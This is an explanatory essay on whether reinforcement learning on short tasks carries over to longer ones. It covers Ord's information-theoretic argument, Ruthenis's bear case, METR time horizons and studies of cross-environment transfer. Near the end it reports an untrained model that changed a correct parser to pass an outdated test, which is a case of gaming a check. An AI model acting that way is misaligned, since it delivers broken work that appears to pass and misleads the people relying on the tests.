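# Whether reinforcement learning on short tasks carries over to longer ones

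## What it means for training to carry over to longer tasks

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, go through two main kinds of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large amount of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and an algorithm adjusts it to make the kinds of attempts that earn a reward more likely. Developers want these models to carry out projects that take people weeks or months. Researchers disagree about whether RL on much shorter tasks will make them able to do so.

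The philosopher Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), writes that AI developers relied almost entirely on pre-training from 2018 to 2023. They have since shifted towards large amounts of RL on top of a pre-trained model. The research organisation Epoch AI traces the current wave of RL to OpenAI's o1, which was trained on maths and coding problems with checkable answers. Laboratories have since widened the range of tasks. Chetan Rane, a manager at the data company Scale AI, told Kantrowitz (*Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, 2026) that RL went from probably less than a quarter of the company's training work to more than half in about six months.

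### One coding task, from first command to reward

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, keeps a collection of tasks that skilled people have attempted while being timed. One task is to write a Python script that converts data files from one format to another. The person or model has to infer the conversion rules from example files. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put this task at 56 minutes in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

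Pre-training gives a model much of what it needs here, because the training text includes a lot of Python and many data files. But it only trains the model to predict the next token, and a model can get very good at that without ever completing a task.

Developers turn the model into an agent by adding a program, called a scaffold or harness, that passes the model's commands to a computer and passes the results back. In an attempt at the conversion task, the model might list the files, open an example input and its matching output, write a script and run it. If the dates come out in the wrong order, the model might change one line, run the script again and submit it as finished. Each command and its result make up a step, and the whole attempt is a rollout. A grading program then tests the script on files that were not among the examples, and returns 1 if every output matches and 0 otherwise.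 This single number, given only at the end, is an outcome reward.

Training needs many such rollouts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), describes a thousand agents trying to build the same missing software feature in parallel, each with an identical copy of the code. Some succeed and some fail, and the algorithm makes the choices in the successful rollouts more probable and those in the failed ones less probable.

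When training scores a whole rollout with a single number, the score doesn't show which steps mattered. If a rollout succeeds despite a pointless detour, the detour is reinforced too. Working out which steps caused the success or failure is the problem of credit assignment. Over many rollouts the accidents tend to average out, but in a longer rollout the single score has to cover more steps.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is easily confused with RL, a developer collects examples of good attempts and trains the model to imitate them. The model receives no reward and gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, so a result about SFT is at best indirect evidence about RL.

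### Three measures of length

We can measure the length of the conversion task in dependent steps, in tokens or in the time a skilled human would take. People arguing about "long tasks" often switch between these measures without saying so.

A task's horizon is its number of dependent steps, which are decisions that rely on the results of earlier decisions. Tokens measure how much text the model reads and writes, which matters for cost and for the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Skilled-human time is how long the task takes a skilled person, in this case 56 minutes.

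A task that takes a person a long time can take a model only a few steps. If the model spots all the rules at once and writes a correct script on the first try, 56 minutes of human work takes about five steps. This is not unusual. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes agents' speed largely to their taking fewer actions than people, since they can often write code in one go.

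Suppose instead that the script halts at the first mismatch, and that every repair exposes another. Somebody who knows the formats could make forty repairs in ten minutes, at fifteen seconds each, but the agent would need eighty dependent steps, an edit and a run for each repair. A developer could shorten that chain by giving the agent a command that lists every mismatch at once, so that one or two rounds of repair replace the forty. Changing a task so that it needs fewer decisions is called horizon reduction.

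The number of tokens used on a task can grow even when the task itself gets no longer. If the example files run to hundreds of pages, the token count rises sharply while the number of decisions stays the same. The token count also depends on the model. Ord notes that the first version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens on problems from a mathematics competition, and that the May 2025 version used about 23,000. The problems would still have taken a person the same amount of time.

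How long a task takes a human depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that on a set of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Nobody has measured this ratio for the conversion task, but if it were the same, the work that took a newcomer 56 minutes would take the person who designed the formats about 3 to 11 minutes.

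Doing a thousand conversions, each with its own unrelated rules, takes about a thousand times as many tokens and human hours as doing one. But the longest chain of dependent decisions stays about the same, because a thousand people could each do one conversion at the same time. METR likewise treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which a fitted curve predicts that a model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. The curve gives the probability of success as σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, β sets the steepness and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. When *t* equals *h*, the predicted probability of success is one half.

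A two-hour time horizon therefore means that the model can replace two hours of serial human labour half the time, not that it can work for two hours (METR, 2026). Time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019 on METR's mostly software tasks, but that growth alone doesn't show how many dependent steps the models have learned to manage.

Patel's argument shows how different measures of length get confused. He cites the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, on why models get worse when their context is very full. Amodei's explanation is that a model trained at a short context length may degrade when its developer serves it at a long one. Patel takes this as a hint that RL on short horizons need not generalise to long ones, but adds that he may be reading too much into it. He probably is, because Amodei's remark was about tokens, and a model can degrade on a very long document while making only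 three decisions.

### Three claims that can come apart

Length transfer occurs when training improves a model's performance on tasks longer than any it was trained on. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on one-hour conversion tasks and then, with no further training, has it move a company's entire database to a new system, which would take a skilled person two weeks. If the training raised the model's success rate on the migration, length transfer has occurred.

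The curriculum claim is weaker. It is that training on short tasks makes it possible to begin training on longer ones. A curriculum is a schedule that starts with short or easy tasks and lengthens them as the model improves. Outcome rewards provide no training signal when every rollout fails, because every attempt gets the same reward. A model fresh from pre-training might fail the migration in all of a thousand attempts. After practice on one-hour conversions, it might succeed in twenty of them, and then training on the migration itself can begin. If only this claim is true, short tasks prepare the model for training on long ones, but somebody still has to build the long tasks and pay for the rollouts.

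Breadth transfer is transfer between different kinds of task, rather than from short tasks to longer ones. An example would be a model getting better at tax returns after practising converting data files. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, a 2026 paper, points out that most work on RL for agents tests them in settings much like the ones they trained in, so whether their skills transfer to unfamiliar environments remains an open question. Rane, who sells this kind of training, told Kantrowitz that there is proof of some generalisation, "but there are fundamental limitations."

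None of these claims implies the others. A model might learn to migrate databases of any size and still be very bad at tax returns. It might improve at every office task that fits into an hour but still go wrong in the second week of a longer one. Or it might show no improvement on the long task that a user would notice, yet succeed just often enough for training on it to work. The essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, about a family of RL algorithms that learn to estimate how much future reward each action will bring, makes a similar distinction between "depth", meaning longer-horizon problems, and "width", meaning a larger number of tasks that need not be any harder. According to the essay, many scaling studies have shown progress on width, but this does not establish progress on depth.

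A single experiment can easily combine the claims. *h1* (2025) trained models on chains of short problems, using outcome rewards and a curriculum of growing lengths, and reports gains on long chains, harder maths benchmarks and other kinds of reasoning problem. Gains on chains no longer than those in the curriculum support the curriculum claim. Evidence of length transfer has to come from chains longer than any the model trained on, and the gains on other kinds of reasoning concern breadth.

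### The argument for doubt

In its simplest form, the case against relying on short tasks runs as follows.

1. Gains from pre-training spread widely, to nearly everything people write about.
2. Gains from RL stay close to the tasks in the training.
3. Long tasks need skills that short tasks never exercise.
4. So gains on short tasks may not chain into ability at long ones.

The premise about pre-training explains why people might doubt the conclusion, but the conclusion doesn't strictly depend on it. Users of earlier models got used to seeing progress in one area come with progress in many others, and they would naturally expect the same from RL. Ord thinks this expectation will increasingly fail, because RL on long tasks gives a model far less information to learn from per unit of computation.

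The argument also applies a claim about kinds of task to lengths of task. If RL gains are limited to tasks similar to those used in training, they will fail to carry over to longer tasks only if a two-week task is, in effect, a different kind of task from a one-hour one. The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise about missing skills. Plausible examples of such skills are noticing in the second week that an assumption from the first day was false, and keeping notes that will still make sense after the details have been forgotten, neither of which is needed for an hour of data conversion.

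But the agent that ran its script, saw the wrong dates and went back to fix the line was also catching its own mistake, on a smaller scale. I don't think we can tell from the premises whether catching a two-week-old mistake takes the same skill over a longer gap or a different skill.

 

A model may also have learned a good deal about long projects from pre-training text, which includes project diaries, histories and accounts of what went wrong in long undertakings. Short RL would then only have to bring that knowledge into use, so its narrowness would matter less. Even if every premise holds, the conclusion counts only against length transfer and not against the curriculum claim, because a laboratory that finds a skill missing can train on tasks that exercise it, if it can afford them.

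### An old gap in the research

The question predates current agents. Kwa and colleagues credit Richard Ngo with the idea of comparing AI with people by the time a task takes, and cite related ideas from Joe Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra. In Cotra's forecasts of advanced AI, the computation needed was proportional to the length of the training task, so the guess about that length could change the forecast a lot.

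In the early 2020s, the essayist Gwern Branwen remarked that, as far as he knew, nobody had examined how learning scales with the length of an episode (the older RL word for a rollout). Researchers had measured how performance in games such as Go and Ms. Pac-Man improved with the number of episodes, but the length of the game either stayed fixed or changed along with something else, such as the strength of the opponent. A proper test would need an environment where length could be changed on its own, and he couldn't find a good one. Many arcade games, for example, are effectively a series of short games.

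Gwern doubted that longer tasks are reliably harder, even though the same reward has to cover more possibilities. A chess grandmaster may lose a very fast game and win a slow one, because extra time is also a chance to correct errors. He also brought up OpenAI Five, a team of bots for the video game Dota 2. By his rough estimate, its training looked only about a minute ahead, yet the bots learned to accept losses in a battle for a prize that paid off 20 or 30 minutes later. That is suggestive, but the bots played whole games in training, so it isn't a clean case of transfer from short tasks to longer ones. A later toy experiment with images of handwritten digits varied the horizon directly. The number of samples needed rose linearly with the horizon, but theNIST-style digit task is very different from a real long task such as a database migration.

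There are three competing views on whether training on short tasks carries over to longer ones. Ord hypothesizes that RL improves a model's ability at the tasks it trains on and does little for others, presumably including long projects. According to Patel, the big laboratories expect training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments to teach a general ability to keep making progress for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. Zhang and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*, hope that what a model learns on short tasks will carry over through the harness, which can break a long task into calls that each look familiar to the model.

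## The view that reinforcement learning improves only what it is trained on

Toby Ord's argument for this view starts with how much a model can learn from each token. In pre-training, the model can learn something from every token, whereas in reinforcement learning an outcome reward may come only once in a million tokens. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord estimates the size of this gap and then guesses how it affects the model's abilities. His estimate is fairly secure, but the view depends on his guess about abilities.

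### Counting the bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one token from *N* equally likely ones takes log₂ *N* bits. GPT-3 uses about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, or 15.6 and 16.6 bits, so Ord takes 16 bits as the most a model can learn from one token of text. In practice it learns less, because some tokens are much more common than others. A model that has learned only how common each token is can learn about 11 bits from the next one. A model trained on trillions of tokens can predict much of what comes next, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token remain to be learned for most of pre-training.

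He checks this against the size of GPT-4. By his figures, the model has about 10¹² parameters, which can store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and it trained on about 10¹³ tokens. That is about 3 bits of storage per token. The match surprised him, and he suspects that waste in learning and waste in storage roughly cancel out.

For RL, suppose the model succeeds at a task with probability *p*. A pass-or-fail reward then carries at most

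H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. This is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time. It falls to about 0.08 bits at a success rate of 99% (or of 1%), and to about 0.01 bits when one attempt in a thousand succeeds, because the result is then hardly ever a surprise.

Ord then divides by the length of the rollout. For reasoning models of o1's generation, he assumes at least 10,000 tokens per rollout. For agents, he starts from METR's tests of o3, a later OpenAI model, which succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people 1.5 hours. METR let o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, including the text it read, and Ord guesses that about 1 million of these were output.

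| Training signal | Tokens per signal | Most bits per token | Shortfall against late pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token, late in pre-training | 1 | about 3 | none |
| Outcome reward, reasoning problem | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 30,000 times |
| Outcome reward, 1.5-hour task | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 3 million times |
| Outcome reward, one-month project | about 107 million | about 0.00000001 | about 320 million times |

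The last row extends Ord's figures to a project of 160 working hours, assuming that token counts grow in proportion to human time. Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman on this prospect: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress." The gap in cost is probably even wider. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post replying to Ord, points out that a model has to generate its rollouts token by token, which uses the hardware less efficiently than reading existing text.

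Ord presents these figures as upper limits, and a model may learn much less from either kind of training. Developers can also raise the limit for RL by giving partial credit. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Even with all 32, the limit for a million-token rollout would be more than 90,000 times lower than for pre-training. Rewarding every token would raise the limit far more, because it would then grow with the length of the rollout. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post on the same calculation, therefore treats the one-bit limit as a design choice rather than a fundamental limitation of RL. But rewarding the separate steps of a rollout requires judging them reliably, and Dwarkesh Patel notes in *bits per sample* that developers have so far found it hard to build useful measures of this kind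 for language models.

The count also gives laboratories a reason to prefer short tasks. A 10,000-token rollout on a task the model already passes 99% of the time still provides up to 0.000008 bits per token, eight times as much as a million-token rollout at the ideal success rate of 50%. So if Ord's numbers are roughly right, it matters a great deal whether short-task training carries over to longer tasks, which his calculation doesn't establish.

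### From few bits to narrow gains

If RL provides so little information, its success needs explaining. Reasoning models have solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and agents have done difficult software engineering. Ord's "best guess" is that RL can make a model extremely good at what it trains on, while improving it much less elsewhere than pre-training would have.

Ord's main precedents are the game-playing agents that DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, built with RL. They quickly became much better than people at Atari games and Go. DeepMind had hoped that practice on one Atari game would help agents with others, but it usually hindered them. Its superhuman Go agent, in Ord's words, "couldn't play tic-tac-toe against a child."

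In pre-training, by contrast, a model trained on thousands of other subjects for every one that developers had in mind, such as fashion advice and the politics of the Ming dynasty. So progress in one area used to come with progress in others, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that surprised even the people releasing them. Ord expects fewer such surprises as RL takes up more of training.

The Atari comparison is weaker than it looks because those agents began with no knowledge, so RL had to teach them everything, including how to make sense of the screen. A language model already knows about many games and many kinds of work when RL starts. Training on one Atari game didn't help agents play another, which shows that RL doesn't create general knowledge from a narrow task. This result is much weaker evidence about what happens when RL adjusts a model that already has general knowledge.

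Ord put the claim somewhat differently in Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that RL is limited to abilities whose results can be checked and which the industry cares enough about to train heavily, so benchmarks have become less representative of unmeasured abilities. This version doesn't depend on the bit count, and would hold even if RL taught models a great deal per token, as long as laboratories kept training on a narrow set of tasks. It also leaves open the possibility that a wider set of tasks would produce wider gains.

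### What a larger amount of RL buys

While the first essay is about how much a model could learn, a second essay, Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale* (2025), examines how much models have actually improved. It compares using more computation for RL during training with using more for inference, which means running the finished model and letting it write more tokens before it answers.

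When OpenAI announced o1, it published two graphs of the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. One showed the score rising with RL computation and the other with inference computation, each over about a hundredfold increase. Extra inference took the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while extra RL took it from about 33% to 66%. A tenfold increase therefore added about 30 percentage points for inference and about 16 for RL. Ord concludes that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so 10,000 times more RL raises the score as much as 100 times more inference.

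A later OpenAI graph covering both o1 and o3 gives some support. The score on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% over a ten-thousandfold increase in RL. Ord also finds that o3, trained with about ten times as much RL as o1, needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. This fits the rule.

RL also makes the extra inference useful. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model probably derived from it. The reasoning model was somewhat better at the same number of tokens, but most of its advantage came from its ability to make productive use of about 30 times as many. This is a kind of improvement with length, though the length is in tokens rather than dependent steps, and it appears on problems much like those used in training.

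Increasing RL was cheap at first because laboratories had been doing so little of it. If RL adds 1% to the cost of pre-training, ten times as much RL raises the total cost by only about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, suggested that RL for its Grok 4 already cost as much as pre-training by July 2025.

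The evidence for the ten-thousandfold figure is thin. It comes only from OpenAI's graphs, which mostly cover one kind of mathematics problem and leave the absolute amounts of computation off the axes. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) makes this criticism and adds that better methods can make RL itself more productive. It cites an experiment in which a newer RL recipe gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in computation as GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm. The experiment was much smaller than OpenAI's training runs, so it doesn't provide a corrected figure for o1 or o3, but it suggests that treating Ord's slope as a fixed property of RL is unwise. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that the gains from RL come largely with longer outputs.

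Ord says that the poor returns fit his earlier argument about information, but they fit it only partly. If RL were always a million times less informative than pre-training, it would need a million times more computation to reach any given score, and its curve would have the same slope further to the right. The curve would be flatter only if the disadvantage grew during training, which could happen if rollouts get longer. If the average rollout length grows in proportion to the number of training updates, a hundred times more computation allows only ten times more updates. That would halve the slope even if the model learned just as much from each update.

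In the 2026 thread, Ord estimated that computation had strongly boosted AI progress since 2020 and that this boost would roughly halve. He expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026," and thought RL still had room for at least two more tenfold increases. He also acknowledged that a new way of using computation might take over. These claims are about the cost of further gains, and RL could be expensive even if what it teaches carries over to longer tasks.

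### Ruthenis's bear case

Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025), published about six months before Ord's first essay, takes a stronger position. Ruthenis, a writer on the forum LessWrong, expected RL to turn language models into reliable tools for some fixed tasks and environments, but wrote that they would "reliably fall flat on their faces" outside those settings.

He pictures a model's competence as a set of separate points, each with a small neighbourhood around it. A person who can do one task can usually do a very similar one, but he argues that a model may do the first superbly and fail at the second, because its training data contained a solution to the first and nothing close enough to the second. In this picture, RL adds more points but never joins them into a general skill.

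Long tasks are a particular problem because the agent's own earlier actions create unfamiliar situations. Two weeks into moving a company's database, an agent may face tables it renamed on the third day and a workaround it added on the fifth, a combination that no training example contains. Ruthenis defines genuine agency as "remaining on-target across long inferential distances," which means still pursuing the goal after the situation has become very complicated to describe in terms of the patterns the model first memorised. In March 2025 he saw little progress on this since GPT-3.5. Software agents broke down when a codebase became complex enough, and game-playing agents got stuck in loops. He thought that learning more patterns made models useful for only marginally more tasks.

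Ruthenis argues that a longer task is a different kind of task because the agent's own earlier decisions have changed it. This is a reason to doubt that training on short tasks carries over to longer ones, and it is missing from Ord's bit count.

Events have tested some of his forecasts:

- **FrontierMath.** He mostly expected models to beat this set of very hard mathematics problems by the end of 2025, but allowed that it might take years. In December 2025, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 scored about 27% on a low reasoning setting. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, and Epoch AI had declared that tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).
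- **Mathematics in general.** He didn't expect longer reasoning to lead to models solving mathematics, and wrote that if it did, his other predictions might fail too. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with machine-checkable proofs. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) adds OpenAI's warning that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Mathematics isn't solved, but his exception looks much less remote than it did.
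- **Agents.** He counted Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models that had turned out largely as he expected. METR measured its time horizon at 60 minutes in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and later put that of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It's hard to call that marginal.

The mathematics results show deep skill in a subject where a program can often check the answer. They don't show that this skill spreads to subjects without such checks, which is what he mainly doubted. The METR result counts more directly against him, though he had already objected that METR's tasks are unrealistically tidy. An agent that finishes a tidy 16-hour task might still fail at a messy one.

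His forecast for GPT-5 and its successors is hard to score. He expected "meaningless benchmark jumps" without fundamental change, so higher benchmark scores don't refute it. He was also talking about scaling up pre-training, whereas much of GPT-5's ability came from RL. His prediction that language models will still be just tools in the 2030s can't be tested for several years.

### Whether few bits must mean narrow gains

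The number of bits measures how much a model has learned, but not where the learning applies. Suppose a pre-trained model already has 1,000 working habits, and training only has to select the best one. That takes about 10 bits. If the habit is to test work before handing it in, those 10 bits will help with data conversion, tax returns and database migrations. Memorising a ten-digit telephone number takes about 33 bits and helps with almost no task except recalling that number.

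A Hacker News commenter, bogtog, suggests that sparse rewards might even favour general learning. A rollout may contain a hundred small decisions, and the single reward slightly affects all of them. Over many rollouts, a habit that helps in many contexts is therefore reinforced more often than a trick that works on only one problem. This mechanism is plausible, but bogtog offers no experiment to show that it outweighs other effects in practice.

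Patel gives a reason why reinforcement learning on short tasks might not carry over to longer ones. An outcome reward is the same whether a rollout succeeded through a general method or by matching the problem to a familiar trick. At the start of training, the model is much more likely to try the trick, so the trick is rewarded and becomes more common, while the general method becomes rarer. Patel thinks this could explain why models that excel at coding competitions still leave foreseeable bugs throughout a codebase. He says longer tasks might force models to find the general method, but worries that they won't.

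So RL can select a general habit or a narrow trick, and both may need only a few bits. The outcome depends on which one the model tries more often and on whether the training tasks ever penalize the trick. Neither factor depends on the number of bits per token.

A related reply is that the bits RL provides tend to be more useful than those from pre-training. Much of what pre-training teaches is useless for any practical task, such as the exact wording of a hastily written comment on a discussion board, which is Ord's own example. An outcome reward always concerns whether the task was done. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, this explains why RL can produce large gains within a few hundred or a few thousand training updates, and sometimes within ten. The post also reports that RL works better than repeated supervised fine-tuning on the model's own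 successful rollouts, even though fine-tuning provides a target at every token and so supplies far more bits by a simple count. It gives no figures for this comparison and describes its whole argument as speculative.

The post concludes, like Ord, that RL gains are narrow, but gives a different cause. RL rewards a small set of tasks, so the model improves at those. On this account, pre-training appears to generalise further only because predicting all kinds of text amounts to practising a huge variety of tasks. If that is right, more varied RL should produce broader gains, whereas if the shortage of bits were the cause, more variety would just spread the same small number of bits over more tasks.

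The post accepts that the shortage limits how far RL can take a model. RL works when the model needs only a small, precise adjustment, but it can't teach something as large as a language from scratch. Ordinary internet text contains few examples of agents at work, so developers add a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the behaviour they want. RL then starts from a model that already succeeds some of the time.

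A related dispute is whether RL adds abilities or only selects ones the model already had. Patel favours selection, at least for language models. He argues that a model that almost never succeeds gets almost no information from its rewards, so RL can only improve what the model can already sometimes do. He grants that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, discovered a new strategy. But AlphaGo learned partly by playing against itself, and an evenly matched opponent keeps the success rate near one half.

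Epoch AI maintains that RL has let models do tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of extra inference, including many of METR's. This can be true even if RL only selects among things the model could already do. Suppose a task has 100 dependent steps and any mistake causes failure. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about once in 38,000 attempts. If RL raises that rate to 99% by making the model do what it usually does more consistently, it will finish more than a third of the time. A user would see a model that can suddenly do the task, even though it could already do each step.

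Real agents can often recover from mistakes, so the exact figures aren't reliable. But the example shows that selection is enough for transfer to longer tasks when the model already performs every step fairly well and only needs to be more reliable. If the long task contains a step the model never gets right, which might be true of catching a two-week-old mistake, selection isn't enough, because RL on short tasks would have had no correct attempts at that step to select.

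## The view that many varied tasks teach general persistence

If reinforcement learning improves a model only at the tasks it practises, one answer is to train it on nearly every kind of task. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel describes this as the big research bet that the AI laboratories are making. He has in mind thousands of training environments that simulate workplaces, each with its own tools, files and grading program. No collection of tasks covers every job, so the bet depends on the model learning something common to all jobs, such as how to keep making progress for weeks when things go wrong.

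This wording is Patel's, not a laboratory's. Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta (2026) describe the situation more modestly in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They write that developers usually train agents on a narrow set of tasks and then deploy them on a much wider range. They aim to find the training environments that least damage a model's other abilities.

Patel also sets out the optimists' case. A model in training may need a million times as much experience as a person to learn the same thing, but the developer pays for that training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Users care about how well the finished model learns within a session. New employees often take six months to become useful, and an optimist would say that six months of experience might eventually fit into a model's context window.

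### Why variety might favour general habits

Suppose a training set has 27 equally common kinds of office task. A shortcut that works in one spreadsheet program raises the success rate by 20 points on one kind of task, which raises the average by only 0.7 points. A habit of checking finished work might add just 3 points on each kind, but that raises the average by 3 points. Training on the whole set would then strengthen the habit more than the shortcut, while training on the spreadsheet tasks alone would strengthen the shortcut more.

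In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) argue that the variety of tasks in a real training set with 27 categories taught general habits of persistence. They work for Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers. Checking work, recovering from errors and keeping notes are good candidates for these habits because they help with almost any task that has many steps.

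The argument holds only if the model occasionally shows the habit before training and the environments require the model to use it. If every environment reports each mistake as soon as it occurs, the model gains nothing by looking for mistakes, however many environments there are.

### Training in one environment and testing in others

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* measures how much training in one environment improves performance in others. The researchers used five environments: an online shop (WebShop), a search engine for answering questions (SearchQA), a Minecraft crafting game (TextCraft), a simulated household (AlfWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). They trained two small models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on one environment at a time and tested them on all five.

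| Trained on | 3B model: gain there | 3B model: average gain elsewhere | 7B model: gain there | 7B model: average gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| AlfWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

The smaller model's AlfWorld score rose from 13 to 92, while its average score in the four unseen environments rose by only 5 points. Scores rose more when the training and test environments needed similar skills. For example, training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score by 18 points. An untrained agent tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search bar, while one trained on SearchQA searched for the important details.

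Training on BabyAI, however, cut the 7B model's WebShop score from 29 to 10. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and the researchers think the model came to depend on that list. They also found that trained agents often became overconfident and skipped further checks. These errors made up more than a tenth of the failures in every setting, which is some evidence against the theory that RL teaches models to check their work.

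Training on one environment is nearly the opposite of the varied training that laboratories are thought to be relying on. The same researchers also trained models on two environments in sequence and tested them on the other three, but the added variety didn't reliably help. Training on TextCraft alone had raised the 7B model's WebShop score to 38, but adding BabyAI afterwards lowered it to 23, below its starting score. Training on all five environments together gave good results on all five, but left no unseen environment to test.

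Liu and colleagues got worse results. They used RL to train Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on one of four environments and tested it on the others, repeating each experiment three times. They did this both with and without supervised fine-tuning (SFT) beforehand. In 16 of the 18 comparisons they report, RL lowered the score in the unseen environment.

Some environments did less damage than others, and the realistic ones had no advantage. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 18% in SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, lowered its score to 13%. Training instead on AlfWorld, which resembles SciWorld much more closely, lowered it to 10%. Liu and colleagues found that the least harmful environments gave the agent a lot of text to sift through and required long plans. This could easily be a coincidence because there were only four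 environments, and they call the evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

They then tested the first of these properties directly by adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw. In AlfWorld, for example, the agent might read that a monitor showed a shopping page. Compared with ordinary RL, this raised the fine-tuned model's combined score in unseen environments by a relative 7% after AlfWorld training, 33% after WebShop training and 6% after Sokoban training. Even the 33% improvement only brought the model back to about where it had been before RL, so the distractions mostly prevented losses.

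The SFT stage also reduced the losses, but only in the environments it covered. When the researchers trained on WebShop, the AlfWorld score fell by 58% without prior SFT and by 22% with it. Sokoban wasn't in the SFT data, and its score rose by 2% without SFT and fell by 36% with it. This is a reason to train on many environments, but the view that varied tasks teach general persistence needs the benefit to extend to environments outside the training data.

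All these models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results from *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* and Liu and colleagues may be weak evidence about a much larger model that already knows a good deal about the work. *Playing with Fire* tests this possibility with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards. The researchers presented the game through three scaffolds, which gave the model different amounts of information about the state of the game and left it to work out the rest.

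A 4-billion-parameter model improved a lot on the scaffolds it trained with, but failed on a new one that required basic knowledge of the game. A 120-billion-parameter model, which played better before RL, transferred its gains to every unseen scaffold. The researchers conclude that transfer depends on prior competence. The models differed in size as well as competence, so we can't tell from this comparison which mattered, but either would suggest that experiments on small models understate how much transfer the laboratories can expect.

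The smaller model did benefit indirectly. The researchers trained it on 10,000 exercises in working out hidden information in Hanabi, almost none of which it could initially solve in one attempt. Afterwards, it solved 37% of a set of hard logic problems unrelated to Hanabi at least once in eight attempts, up from 15%. Further training on Hanabi raised this to 61%. The exercises also roughly halved the number of training steps it later needed to reach a given level of reward. These results fit the curriculum claim better than the claim about general habits, because training on one hard task made later training easier even though the skill itself didn't carry over to a new scaffold.

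### Office work that improved coding

The best evidence for general habits comes from Surge AI, which has a commercial interest in the result. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 122 billion parameters on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars and web searches. None of the tasks involved software engineering, and a successful rollout typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use.

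The model nevertheless improved from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 problems from real software projects, and from 44.9% to 47.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests command-line work. It also gained between 3.5 and 9.6 points on three tests of tool use. The largest gain was on Toolathlon, but the training set used some of Toolathlon's tools, so the coding results are better evidence of broad improvement.

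The model also worked differently. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of rollouts in which it ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. It reread less of what it had already seen, and its changes added about a quarter as many lines of code as before.

Ritchie and colleagues compared rollouts from before and after training on 103 tasks that only the trained model solved. In one task, the model had to write a parser that preserved certain control characters. The untrained model wrote it correctly, then changed it to pass an old test that required one of those characters to be removed. The trained model recognised that the test was out of date. In a course-scheduling task, the untrained model noted that first-year courses weren't allowed, but chose one anyway while fixing an overloaded semester. In both cases, the untrained model lost track of the original goal while dealing with a local problem.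 Surge AI compares the training to a junior engineer who spends a year planning weddings and comes back better at reviewing code.

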